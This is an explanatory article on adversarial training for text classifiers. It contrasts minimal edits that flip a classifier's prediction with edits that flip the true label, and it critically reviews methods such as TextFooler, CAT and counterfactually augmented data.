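# Minimal label-flipping edits in adversarial training for text classifiers

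## Adversarial training and the two meanings of a flipped label

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news story. Adversarial training is a way to make a classifier more reliable by altering texts until the classifier mislabels them, then retraining it on the altered texts with the correct labels. The idea came from work on images, and researchers have applied it to text since at least 2017. They still disagree about which alterations are worth training on. Some argue for the smallest edits that "flip the label", which in the literature can mean changing either the label the classifier gives a text or the text's correct label.

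A classifier $f$ computes a score, usually a probability, for each label it could give a text $x$. The label with the highest score is its *prediction*, $f(x)$. The *true label*, which many papers call the gold label, is the one a competent human reader would give the text. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) attributes true labels to an idealised judge $O$, and *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) does the same for text. So $O(x)$ is the true label of $x$, and the classifier is right about $x$ when $f(x) = O(x)$. In practice, $O$ is a few annotators who do not always agree. Tramèr and colleagues also let $O$ decline to label an input, which matters for text because automatic edits sometimes produce nonsense.

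A *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one label to another. The classifier represents each text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space, and the boundary divides that space into regions. Two reviews that differ in a single word and receive different predictions lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Human readers also have a boundary, and training is meant to make the classifier's boundary match it. But a finite set of training texts cannot determine the classifier's boundary everywhere. The classifier can also learn to rely on *spurious features*, which correlate with a label in the training data but do not determine it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that classifiers of film reviews were sensitive to mentions of genre, even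 though a film's genre does not determine whether the reviewer liked it.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training looks for inputs near the training examples where the classifier fails. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

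Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $(x, y)$ for an example and its label drawn from the data $D$, $\delta$ for an alteration, and $S$ for the set of alterations the attacker may use. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier gives less probability to the label $y$. The inner maximisation finds the permitted alteration that raises the loss most for each example. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss under these worst-case alterations.

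Suppose the classifier gives a review's correct label a probability of 90%. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is then about 0.1. If a permitted alteration lowers the probability to 10%, the loss rises to about 2.3, and this higher value enters the average.

The label $y$ in the formula does not depend on $\delta$, so an altered input keeps its original label. This is correct only if no alteration in $S$ changes the true label. If one does, the method trains the classifier to give a wrong answer.

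For text, engineers replace the inner maximisation with an attack, a search procedure that looks for a damaging edit but may miss the worst one. Yoo and Qi (2021) describe the resulting loop in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. They first train for one pass over the ordinary data. Before each of three further passes, they run the attack on training texts against the current classifier until they have altered texts numbering 20% of the dataset, skipping any text on which the attack fails. Each altered text keeps its original's label, and the classifier then trains on ordinary and altered texts together, with equal weight on the two losses. Rerunning the attack matters because the classifier's weaknesses change as it learns.

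### Why text is harder than images

With images, the set $S$ is easy to define. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel shift by up to a small fixed amount, usually too little for anyone to notice. But no word lies one hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine", so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and expect to land on real text. Readers can also see any edit to a text. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of the field, draws both contrasts and notes that attacks on text are typically designed to preserve meaning, while attacks on images are designed to be invisible. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) adds that language models are also sensitive to tokenization, the step that splits a text into the units the model processes.

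Some edits are visible but harmless to a human reader. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed one letter in a news item, so that "mood" became "mooP". A reader would take this for a typo, but it changed the story's label from world news to science and technology, which their classifier predicted with 95% confidence.

Replacing whole words is riskier because it can change what a text means. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the sentiment, so the classifier's prediction should change too. To rule out such swaps, they required the new word to have a similar word vector and the same part of speech, and they left function words unchanged. With these restrictions and at most two words changed, they fooled their word-level classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Later attacks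 succeeded much more often, largely by changing more words.

### How a word-substitution attack works

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) divides such attacks into four components. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, usually by checking whether the prediction is now wrong. A transformation generates possible edits, for instance by swapping words for others with similar meanings. Constraints reject edits that differ too much from the original or break its grammar. A search method selects which of the remaining edits to try next.

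The search is needed because a text has too many possible altered versions to test them all. If a text has $N$ words and each has $M$ possible substitutes, Yoo and Qi count $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. A 20-word review with 10 substitutes per word has about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a greedy attack. It ranks the words in a text by how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls when each is deleted. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that make the sentence too dissimilar from the version before the swap. If any remaining candidates change the prediction, the attack returns the one among them closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the classifier's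 confidence the most and moves on to the next word. The attack needs access only to the classifier's outputs.

On IMDb film reviews, this procedure cut the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words on average.

None of this guarantees that a synonym preserves the meaning. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", which a synonym list turns into "the whole competition of human kind". Some altered texts used in training also do not come from successful attacks. TextAttack's augmentation tool applies a transformation and constraints without a goal function, so it doesn't check whether its output fools the classifier. A *generic adversarial example* is an altered text used for training without a check that it is minimal or that it changes the prediction.

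### Four outcomes of an edit

Let $x$ be a text that the classifier labels correctly, and let $x'$ be the edited version. The edit may change the prediction, the true label, both, or neither. The short film review "Perfect performance by the actor", printed by Morris and colleagues, can illustrate all four cases. A BERT-based classifier rated it positive with 99% confidence. When TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier rated it negative with 100% confidence. These predictions are real, but those for the other three edits below are invented for illustration.

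| Edited review | Prediction | True label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawless performance by the actor" | Stays positive | Stays positive | Harmless edit |
| "Spotless performance by the actor" | Changes to negative | Stays positive | Fooling edit |
| "Terrible performance by the actor" | Changes to negative | Changes to negative | Label-changing edit, classified correctly |
| "Far from perfect performance by the actor" | Stays positive | Changes to negative | Label-changing edit, missed change |

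With "flawless," the reader and the classifier both still count the review as praise. "Spotless" gives a *fooling edit*, which changes the classifier's prediction from right to wrong while the true label stays the same, so $f(x') \neq f(x)$ and $O(x') = O(x)$.

"Terrible" and "far from perfect" are both *label-changing edits*, because they change the true label, whatever the classifier predicts. With "terrible" the classifier follows the change. With "far from perfect" it keeps its old answer, perhaps because it has learned to rely on the word "perfect" and to ignore the words in front of it. That is a *missed change*: $f(x') = f(x)$ but $O(x') \neq O(x)$. Here the edit has crossed the human boundary and not the classifier's. (Chen and colleagues call fooling edits "fickle" adversarial examples and missed changes "obstinate" ones.)

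With two labels, these four outcomes cover every case. With three or more, the classifier can also respond to a label-changing edit by switching to the wrong new label.

### Two things called a flip

The "spotless" edit flipped only the classifier's prediction, while the "far from perfect" edit flipped only the true label. Researchers commonly describe either kind of edit as flipping the label.

Luu and Inoue (2023), in *CAT*, look for fooling edits, which flip the model's prediction, and they train on each edited text with the true label of its original. Kaushik and colleagues used label-changing edits and trained on each edited text with its new label. They paid people to revise film reviews so that the opposite label would apply, the text would stay coherent and nothing would change unnecessarily. One worker took a review that called a scene one of the "worst ever" in a sports film, changed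 "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight.

The same edited text would therefore enter the two training sets with opposite labels. If "spotless performance" is added as negative because "the label flipped", the classifier learns its own mistake. It learns a new one if "terrible performance" is added as positive on the assumption that edits preserve the label. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) warns that this second error, assuming that labels never change, can produce an incorrect dataset that harms robustness and accuracy. In that paper, "when the labels flip" refers to the true label.

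The word "counterfactual" is also used in these two ways. A *counterfactual explanation* is a minimal edit that changes a model's prediction, made to show what the prediction depended on. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, generate such edits to answer questions of the form "why this label and not that one?" A human reader need not agree with the new prediction for the edit to serve this purpose. *Counterfactually augmented data*, by contrast, is training data that combines existing examples with minimally edited versions that have different labels, as in the work of Kaushik and colleagues.

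Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote to *Truth or Twist?* that counterfactuals for explaining a model should flip its prediction, while counterfactuals for augmenting training data should flip the ground-truth label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) draws a related distinction, describing adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of its own test items, which experts create by making small edits that change the gold label.

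### Measuring the size and success of an edit

A *minimal edit* is the smallest change found that achieves a stated flip. It may not be the smallest possible, because no search can try every edit of a long text. The flip must be stated because the smallest edit that fools a classifier usually differs from the smallest edit that changes a reader's mind.

The simplest measure of an edit's size is the share of words changed. Ross and colleagues use the word-level Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and divide it by the length of the original. In the five-word text "Perfect performance by the actor", replacing "perfect" with "spotless" is one operation, so the edit has size 1/5, or 0.2. Adding "far from" instead takes two insertions and gives 0.4. On IMDb reviews, MiCE's edits averaged 0.173 and changed the prediction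 every time. At roughly 230 tokens a review, that is about 40 changed tokens, so a "minimal" edit can involve a fair amount of rewriting.

The other usual measure is similarity of meaning. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For example, to compare (3, 4) and (4, 3), one multiplies the entries pairwise and adds the products (24), then divides by the product of the lengths (5 × 5) to get 0.96. Identical texts score 1. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had large language models rewrite texts repeatedly until a classifier's prediction changed. In one set-up, the rewrites of IMDb reviews had an average similarity of 0.895 to their originals, while rewrites of news stories, where the aim was to change the topic, averaged 0.527. How small a minimal edit can be depends heavily on the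 task. Chen and colleagues also caution that high similarity does not prove that the meaning survived.

*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack makes the classifier err. In the TextFooler test on IMDb, the BERT classifier was right about 909 of every 1,000 reviews before the attack and 136 after it, so the attack succeeded on 773 of the 909, or 85%. This rate depends on how many edits the attacker may make. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) instead mainly measures robustness to word swaps by how many edits an attack needs to succeed.

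*Label flip rate* is the share of edited texts whose label changes, but papers differ on which label they count. *iFlip* counts changes in the prediction of the classifier under study. *Truth or Twist?*, which shares two authors with *iFlip*, counts changes in the true label, as judged by other models or human readers. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) mixes the two by comparing the prediction on the edited text with the true label of the original. Under that definition, a text that the classifier already got wrong counts as flipped even if the edit didn't change the prediction.

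A flip rate is therefore meaningful only if we know who or what judged the labels. Suppose someone edits 100 reviews that a classifier labeled correctly. The classifier changes its prediction on 90 of them, and human readers find that the true label has changed on 60. The label flip rate is 90% with the classifier as judge and 60% with the readers as judge. At least 30 of the edits are fooling edits, which change the classifier's prediction but not the true label.

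## The case for minimal edits that fool the classifier

Luu and Inoue object that earlier adversarial training did not guarantee that the edits to the texts were small or that they changed the classifier's prediction. They hypothesise that training would make classifiers more robust if every edited text met both conditions.

Some adversarial training already uses small edits that fool the classifier. In 2017, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed predictions by altering a single character, and they trained on the results. Yoo and Qi's training loop skips any text on which the attack fails. But other tools, such as TextAttack's augmentation tool, don't check whether an edit changes the prediction, so it is still worth asking why edits should have to be minimal and fool the classifier. These two requirements need separate arguments, because an edit can be tiny without changing the prediction, or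 can change it by rewriting half the text.

### Why the edit should fool the classifier

If the loss on a text is close to zero, the text has almost no effect on a training step. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true label. Its derivative with respect to the classifier's raw score for that label is $p - 1$, so a training step pushes the score up with a strength proportional to $1 - p$.

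| Probability of the true label | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

If an attack swaps a word and the classifier still gives the true label a probability of 0.98, the cross-entropy loss is 0.02. If another swap lowers the probability to 0.30, the loss is 1.20, which is 60 times as high, and the gradient with respect to the true label's logit is 35 times as large. In a batch of 100 altered texts, with 85 at 0.98 and 15 at 0.30, the 15 supply 91% of the total loss, so the computing time spent on the other 85 contributes very little to training.

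### Why the edit should be small

Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a five-word review changed a classifier's prediction. The decision boundary therefore runs between the two texts, and the error lies in the classifier's response to that one word. Training on the edited review with its original label corrects little else. If an attack replaces ten words before the prediction changes, any of 1,023 combinations of those swaps might have been enough. Training can then lower the loss by changing the classifier's response to any of the ten words, including those it already handled correctly.

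Large edits are also more likely to change the true label. If each swap had an independent 5% chance of changing it, ten swaps would change it 40% of the time, and the label kept from the original text would then be wrong.

### The margin argument from image classification

Research on images offers a more formal reason to prefer small changes. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin of a correctly classified input as its distance from the decision boundary:

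$$d_\theta(x, y) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the classifier mislabels } x + \delta$$

They call the $\delta$ that achieves this minimum the "shortest successful perturbation". They prove that lowering the loss at $x + \delta$ for this $\delta$, with a suitable step size, increases the margin.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose that shifting an image further in one direction steadily raises the score of a wrong label relative to the right one, and that the wrong label takes the lead after a shift of 3 units. A training step at exactly 3 puts the right label back in front there, so the classifier now switches to the wrong label somewhere beyond 3. A training step at 6 improves the scores at 6 but does not guarantee any improvement at 3. It can change the scores at every distance, so the switch might even move inward to 2.

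Ding and colleagues use this reasoning to analyse ordinary adversarial training, which sets the same limit on how much each image can be altered. When that limit equals an image's margin, training increases the margin directly. When the limit is smaller, training raises a lower bound on the margin. When it is larger, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink.

Their method therefore chooses the size separately for each image. It runs an attack, then repeatedly halves an interval along the attack's direction to find where the prediction changes. It trains the model on that point with the original label, and stops enlarging an image's margin once it reaches a preset limit.

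They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked the margins of 500 training images. After training with alterations of a fixed size, 37.8% of the images still had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after training with the new method. Fixed-size training seemed to enlarge margins that were already comfortable rather than those of the difficult images. In another test, training with a very large fixed alteration (24 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel) gave only 10.9% accuracy on unaltered images, about the same as guessing. Growing the alteration gradually from zero to the same size raised that to 58.4%.

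These results show that changes that are too large can ruin training, but they don't show that stopping at the boundary is best. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances a loss term for accuracy against one for robustness, has no rule for stopping there. Against attacks of 8 brightness levels, its model was 52.92% accurate, while the best margin-based model was 47.18% accurate. The margin-based model was more accurate only against attacks of 16 levels or more, where both models were usually wrong.

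*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) also argues for mild examples. A strong attack can push an image well past the boundary, into a region full of ordinary images from another class. The classifier must then fit conflicting labels in the same region, which makes it less accurate on unaltered images. The paper's "friendly" adversarial training looks for the altered image with the lowest loss among those the classifier gets wrong by at least a small set amount. In practice, the attack stops at the first wrong prediction or a few steps later.

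On CIFAR-10, their method raised accuracy on unaltered images from 87.30% to 89.34%, while accuracy under a standard 20-step attack barely changed, from 45.80% to 46.13%. When they doubled the alteration allowed in training, accuracy was 87.00% on unaltered images and 49.86% under attack. Training on mild examples therefore improved either ordinary accuracy or robustness over the standard method, with little loss on the other measure.

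Stopping the attack exactly at the flip gave the highest accuracy on unaltered images but lower accuracy under attack than letting it run one step further. The extra step slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. After about two extra steps, robustness stopped improving while accuracy on unaltered images continued to fall.

### Crossing the boundary is not special

Both image papers give better reasons for avoiding excessive alterations than for requiring every alteration to flip the label. In the analysis by Ding and colleagues, training on an alteration that stops short of the decision boundary still raises a lower bound on the margin. When the attack fails to fool the classifier, Zhang and colleagues still keep an altered image, using the version with the highest loss that the attack found.

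With two labels, a text on which the true label's probability is 0.51 counts as a failed attack and has a loss of 0.67, while a text at 0.49 counts as a success and has a loss of 0.71. The two have nearly the same effect on training. Requiring a flip does remove the texts at 0.98, but so would any reasonable threshold. For example, keeping every text whose loss exceeds 0.5 would admit those on which the true label's probability is below about 0.61.

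The two conditions can also conflict. If an edit is useful because it produces a high loss, the best edit is the one that gives the true label the lowest probability. A search for a minimal flip stops as soon as the predicted label changes, when the loss may be only about 0.7. (With three labels, the loss at the boundary is between 0.69 and 1.10, depending on how the probability is spread.) A search that continued until the true label had a probability of 0.10 would produce a loss of 2.30. The case for stopping early therefore has to rest on the dangers of large edits.

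It is also unclear how far the image results carry over to text, where an attack can't move in tiny steps and so can't choose to stop just past the boundary. The "spotless" edit changed only one word, yet it landed far beyond the boundary, leaving the classifier 100% confident in the wrong label. Even if that figure was rounded up from 99.5%, the loss was 5.3. Counting changed words therefore does not reliably identify the mild examples that worked for images.

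### Counterfactual explanations as training data

Luu and Inoue did not need to invent minimal flips, because people who study how to explain classifiers already had methods for producing them. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, state the task as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

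Here $d$ measures the distance between the original text $x$ and the edited text $x'$, and $y'$ is a different label from the one the classifier gave $x$. This is close to the definition of the shortest successful perturbation, with words in place of pixels. They list three properties of a good counterfactual explanation: it changes the prediction, alters few features, and reads like something the classifier might encounter.

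It is hard to achieve all three with existing methods. McAleese and Keane compared five of them on a BERT classifier, using 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. Methods that used the classifier's gradients to substitute words were good at changing the prediction. Large language models wrote more natural text, but their edits often left the prediction unchanged. With iFlip, Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the language model feedback after each attempt, which raised the rate of successful flips by 52.8% on average.

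Careful searches are also slow. MiCE, an editing method by Ross and colleagues, takes about 15 seconds to edit one film review. At that rate, editing 25,000 reviews once would take more than four days, and adversarial training normally repeats its attacks as the classifier changes. MiCE also makes larger edits on harder tasks, changing 17% of the words in film reviews, 26% in newsgroup posts and 33% in reading-test passages.

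Some counterfactual explanations also change the true label. McAleese and Keane give the example of changing "I liked the movie" to "I hated the movie". Anyone reusing the original label has to exclude such edits.

Outside text, *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactual explanations while the model trains and uses them in two ways. It compares completed flips with real examples of the target class, so that the model learns to require realistic changes before it switches labels. It also saves intermediate versions from the search, chooses the most heavily altered one within a size limit, and trains on it as an ordinary adversarial example with the original label, without checking whether the prediction has changed. Across nine datasets, eight of them tabular or synthetic and one of handwritten digits, the trained models were more robust than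 conventionally trained ones. The training combined several loss terms, so this result doesn't isolate the value of the unfinished edits, but it shows that a method built on counterfactuals can work without requiring every adversarial example to flip the prediction.

Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability through Explainability*, use no edited examples at all. They noticed that as a network overfits, meaning that it fits its training data too closely to do well on new data, its counterfactuals move closer to the originals. They therefore changed the training objective to reward distance between the two:

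$$\min_\theta \Big\{ L_{\text{emp}}(\theta) - \alpha\, \overline{\|\delta\|} \Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary average loss, $\overline{\|\delta\|}$ is the average distance from an input to its counterfactual, and $\alpha$ sets how much that distance matters. This objective directly rewards large margins. Compared with training without any such correction, accuracy on new data rose in four of five tests, but two of the gains were under half a percentage point. The largest gain was on photographs, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 74.3%, but a standard penalty on large parameters reached 73.5%. In the remaining test, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 81.0%. These results give the margin idea some support, but the benefit over simpler methods is small.

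### How CAT builds its training set

Luu and Inoue use Counterfactual Adversarial Training (CAT) to test their hypothesis on text. They start with classifiers that other people have trained for two tasks. The first is natural language inference, in which the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The training data for this task is MNLI, which has about 433,000 sentence pairs. The second task is to label tweets from the TweetEval dataset as positive, neutral or negative. Luu's master's thesis, *Improving Robustness of Pre-trained Language Models by Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), describes the same experiments in more detail.

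The first step is to find training examples about which the classifier is uncertain. Luu and Inoue measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the labels:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(i \mid x) \log_2 P(i \mid x)$$

For each task, CAT selects roughly the 1,200 examples on which the classifier's prediction has the highest entropy. These lie near the boundary, so a small edit should be enough to change the prediction. In one example in Luu's thesis, the premise says that some people who could pay for a lawyer are put off by uncertainty about fees, and the hypothesis says that some people can't afford one. The classifier gives the three labels probabilities of 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34, and the entropy, rescaled so that the maximum is 1, is 0.996. Another premise praises a park's mountain views, while the hypothesis calls the park ugly. The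 classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9995, and the entropy is 0.004.

CAT then edits each selected text with a modified version of BAE, an attack that uses a language model to suggest replacement words. A separate tool scores how much each word contributed to the prediction, and the attack starts with the highest-scoring word. It hides that word and uses RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, to predict likely words to fill the gap.

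A replacement word must be the same part of speech as the original and have the same sentiment polarity, according to a dictionary of positive and negative words. The polarity rule is meant to exclude swaps such as "liked" for "hated", so that the original label still applies.

After each replacement, the attack checks whether the classifier's prediction has changed. If it has, the attack saves the edited text and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement and moves on to the next most important word. In Luu's example, the classifier labels "This movie is insane for me" as negative. Replacing "movie" with "film" doesn't change the prediction. Replacing "insane" with "bad" then changes it to positive, and the search ends with "This film is bad for me".

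Finally, CAT gives each edited text the label of its original and continues training the classifier on the edited texts and the uncertain originals together. Luu reports five passes over this set. No human checked the reused labels, which matters because a word's polarity in a dictionary can differ from its effect in a sentence.

This procedure guarantees that each saved edit changes the prediction, but not that the edit is minimal. In the worked example, the swap of "movie" for "film" may have been unnecessary, but the search never goes back to undo it. The method also sets no limit on the number of words changed. In one of Luu's tweets, "the Colts are playing tonight" became "the Colts are losing yesterday", and three other words were replaced. Five of the 19 words (26%) changed, yet the thesis still counts the tweet as positive. TextFooler, which isn't claimed to find minimal edits, changed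 an average of 6.1% of the words in film reviews, though percentages tend to be higher in short texts.

### What CAT achieved

CAT improved accuracy on ordinary test data for both tasks. It also made the classifiers better at handling edited versions of texts they had not seen in training.

| Measure | MNLI, original | MNLI, after CAT | TweetEval, original | TweetEval, after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
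| Accuracy on ordinary test data | 90.01% | 91.44% | 74.20% | 77.15% |
| Accuracy on edited texts | 9.65% | 15.12% | 22.96% | 41.92% |
| Predictions that the edits changed | 97.99% | 89.75% | 96.53% | 59.95% |

After adversarial training, the share of predictions that the edits changed fell by more than a third on tweets, and accuracy on the edited tweets almost doubled. On MNLI, the edits still changed nine in ten predictions.

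The gains on ordinary data are less certain. Luu and Inoue say they tested on random samples of 550 sentence pairs and 750 tweets. In a sample of 550, a rise of 1.43 percentage points is about eight pairs. When they report accuracy on the unedited versions of the texts used in the attack test, the MNLI figure falls slightly, from 90.35% to 90.16%. The tweet figure rises from 74.36% to 75.57%, less than half the gain in the table. They do not explain why these results differ from those in the table.

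The results on edited texts also need careful interpretation because the attack targeted the original classifiers. Luu's examples show the same edited texts given to the classifier before and after CAT, and the thesis describes no new attack on the retrained classifier. The table therefore shows how well CAT protects against edits that worked on the original classifier. An attacker who could search for the retrained classifier's weaknesses would probably succeed more often.

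Some of these edits did not fool the original classifier either. The flip test checks whether the prediction changed and ignores the true label, so an edit can pass by correcting a wrong prediction. The original tweet classifier gave the correct label to 22.96% of the edited tweets, although its prediction had stayed the same on only 3.47%. If the reused labels were right, the edit must have corrected a wrong prediction on at least 19.49% of the tweets. The same subtraction gives at least 7.64% for MNLI. The training edits went through the same test, and they started from texts the classifier was especially uncertain about, where one would expect more mistakes.

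Luu and Inoue also tested both classifiers on ten datasets from other sources. The first four in the table below are for language inference, and the other six are for sentiment. HANS is used to test whether a classifier relies on superficial patterns in sentence structure, while ANLI contains examples people wrote to be difficult for language models.

| Dataset | Test examples | Original | After CAT | Gain in points |
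|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 3,200 | 31.80% | 32.37% | 0.57 |
| NLI Diagnostics | 1,104 | 66.39% | 66.49% | 0.10 |
| FEVER-NLI | 20,000 | 70.70% | 70.87% | 0.17 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 73.13% | 73.75% | 0.62 |
| IMDb film reviews | 25,000 | 77.10% | 78.24% | 1.14 |
| FiQA financial texts | 675 | 76.59% | 78.37% | 1.78 |
| StockTweet | 1,300 | 55.15% | 57.84% | 2.69 |
| Yelp reviews | 50,000 | 68.80% | 69.31% | 0.51 |
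| Financial PhraseBank | 4,846 | 67.51% | 69.17% | 1.66 |
| Amazon reviews | 5,000 | 69.38% | 69.98% | 0.60 |

Accuracy rose on all ten datasets, by an average of about 0.4 points for inference and 1.4 for sentiment. The smallest gain, on NLI Diagnostics, amounts to one more correct prediction. The consistency is encouraging, but the ten results are not independent, because Luu and Inoue tested one retrained classifier on four of the datasets and another on the remaining six. A lucky training run could therefore raise several results at once.

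### The comparisons that are missing

Luu and Inoue compare CAT only with the unmodified classifiers. This comparison can show that the whole procedure helped, but it doesn't test either of the two properties of the edited texts that their hypothesis is about.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the gain in ordinary accuracy is the choice of examples. CAT trains on the uncertain originals as well as their edited versions, and nobody trained a classifier on the originals alone. Those texts already have a high loss. In the example about legal fees, the correct label had a probability of 0.37, so the loss was 0.99 before any edit. If a word swap lowered that probability to 0.35 and changed the prediction, the loss would rise only to 1.05. Starting so close to the boundary makes flips easy to find, but it also makes the edited text only slightly more informative than the original, at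 least as measured by loss. More training on 1,200 difficult examples might have produced much of the gain without any edits.

There is also no comparison with generic adversarial examples, although the hypothesis says that minimal fooling edits should work better than those. Luu and Inoue could have taken the same 1,200 texts, replaced words without checking the prediction, and trained another classifier for the same number of steps. Without such a run, nobody can tell whether CAT's search was worth its cost. (Other researchers have compared random with searched edits, though not using CAT.)

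Even if training on CAT's edits worked better than training on generic examples, that wouldn't show whether the edits helped because they were small or because they fooled the classifier. Every edited text in CAT changes the classifier's prediction, and the search stops at the first edit that does. Separating the two effects would require testing equally small edits that leave the prediction unchanged, and edits that fool the classifier but change many more words. Luu and Inoue tested neither, and they don't report the average size of their edits.

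The way they chose the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, raises a further doubt. For each task they tried three rates and kept the one with "the best result overall". They do not mention holding back separate data for this choice. If they used the reported test results to choose the rate, the retrained classifier had three chances to beat an original that had only one. That could matter for gains of a few tenths of a point, but it probably doesn't explain the 19-point rise on edited tweets.

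## The case for minimal edits that change the true label

CAT edits a text so that the prediction changes while the true label stays the same. Other researchers want edits that change the true label, so that the prediction should change too. For example, an invented review, "a horror film with a terrible script", could be revised to "a horror film with a wonderful script". The two texts have opposite true labels and differ in only one word, so that word must explain the change in label. A classifier that judges by "horror" alone gives both texts the same label and must get one wrong. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes this point about any classifier that relies solely on spurious correlations.

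The same reasoning applies during training. Suppose a simple classifier assigns each word a weight and starts out giving both reviews a 50% chance of being positive. The positive review pushes the weight of "horror" up and the negative review pushes it down, each with a strength of 0.5, so the two pushes cancel out. "Wonderful" receives only the upward push and "terrible" only the downward one, so the classifier learns from the words that determine the label.

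People can write a minimal edit that changes a text's true label without consulting a classifier. Comparing the original with the edited text can also reveal when a classifier fails to change its prediction even though the true label has changed. Edits that try to fool a classifier while keeping the true label the same cannot reveal this failure. In their survey of robustness, Wang and colleagues call the two lines of work complementary and recommend pursuing both.

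### The first counterfactually augmented datasets

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They told the editors to avoid unnecessary changes, so the word "horror" stays in the review when the verdict on the film changes.

The researchers started with 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, after excluding the longest fifth of the collection. Editors spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%, which left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

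The table compares BERT with a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that here gives each word its own weight.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both together | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

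The SVM trained on originals did no better than guessing on the revisions, and the one trained on revisions did little better on the originals. BERT's accuracy fell much less in both cases. The last row shows that size alone does not explain why the combined data helped, since both classifiers did worse on revisions when trained on the same number of texts, all of them originals. They did slightly better on originals, so including revisions slightly reduced ordinary accuracy.

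For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues used SNLI, a collection of about half a million sentence pairs. Editors changed the premise alone and the hypothesis alone to fit each of the two other labels, which gave four revisions per pair and 6,664 for training. Three other workers checked every label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

BERT trained on roughly 1,670 original pairs correctly classified 72.2% of original test pairs and 39.7% of those with a revised premise, where guessing would get about a third right. Training on all half a million original pairs raised accuracy on the revised-premise pairs only to 54.3%. Training on about 8,300 originals and revisions combined raised it to 64.6%, compared with 44.6% for the same number of originals alone. BERT trained only on revisions correctly classified 64.7% of original pairs.

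Kaushik and colleagues tested the argument more directly by training a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, which should make the task impossible. After training on the full SNLI data, it still labeled 69.0% of test pairs correctly, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had used telltale words. On revised premises it scored 15.4%, well below chance. In the combined original and revised data, each original hypothesis appears with three different labels, depending on the premise, so the telltale words no longer predict the label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on that data scored 44.0% on the original test pairs, while one trained on an equal number of original pairs scored 60.2%.

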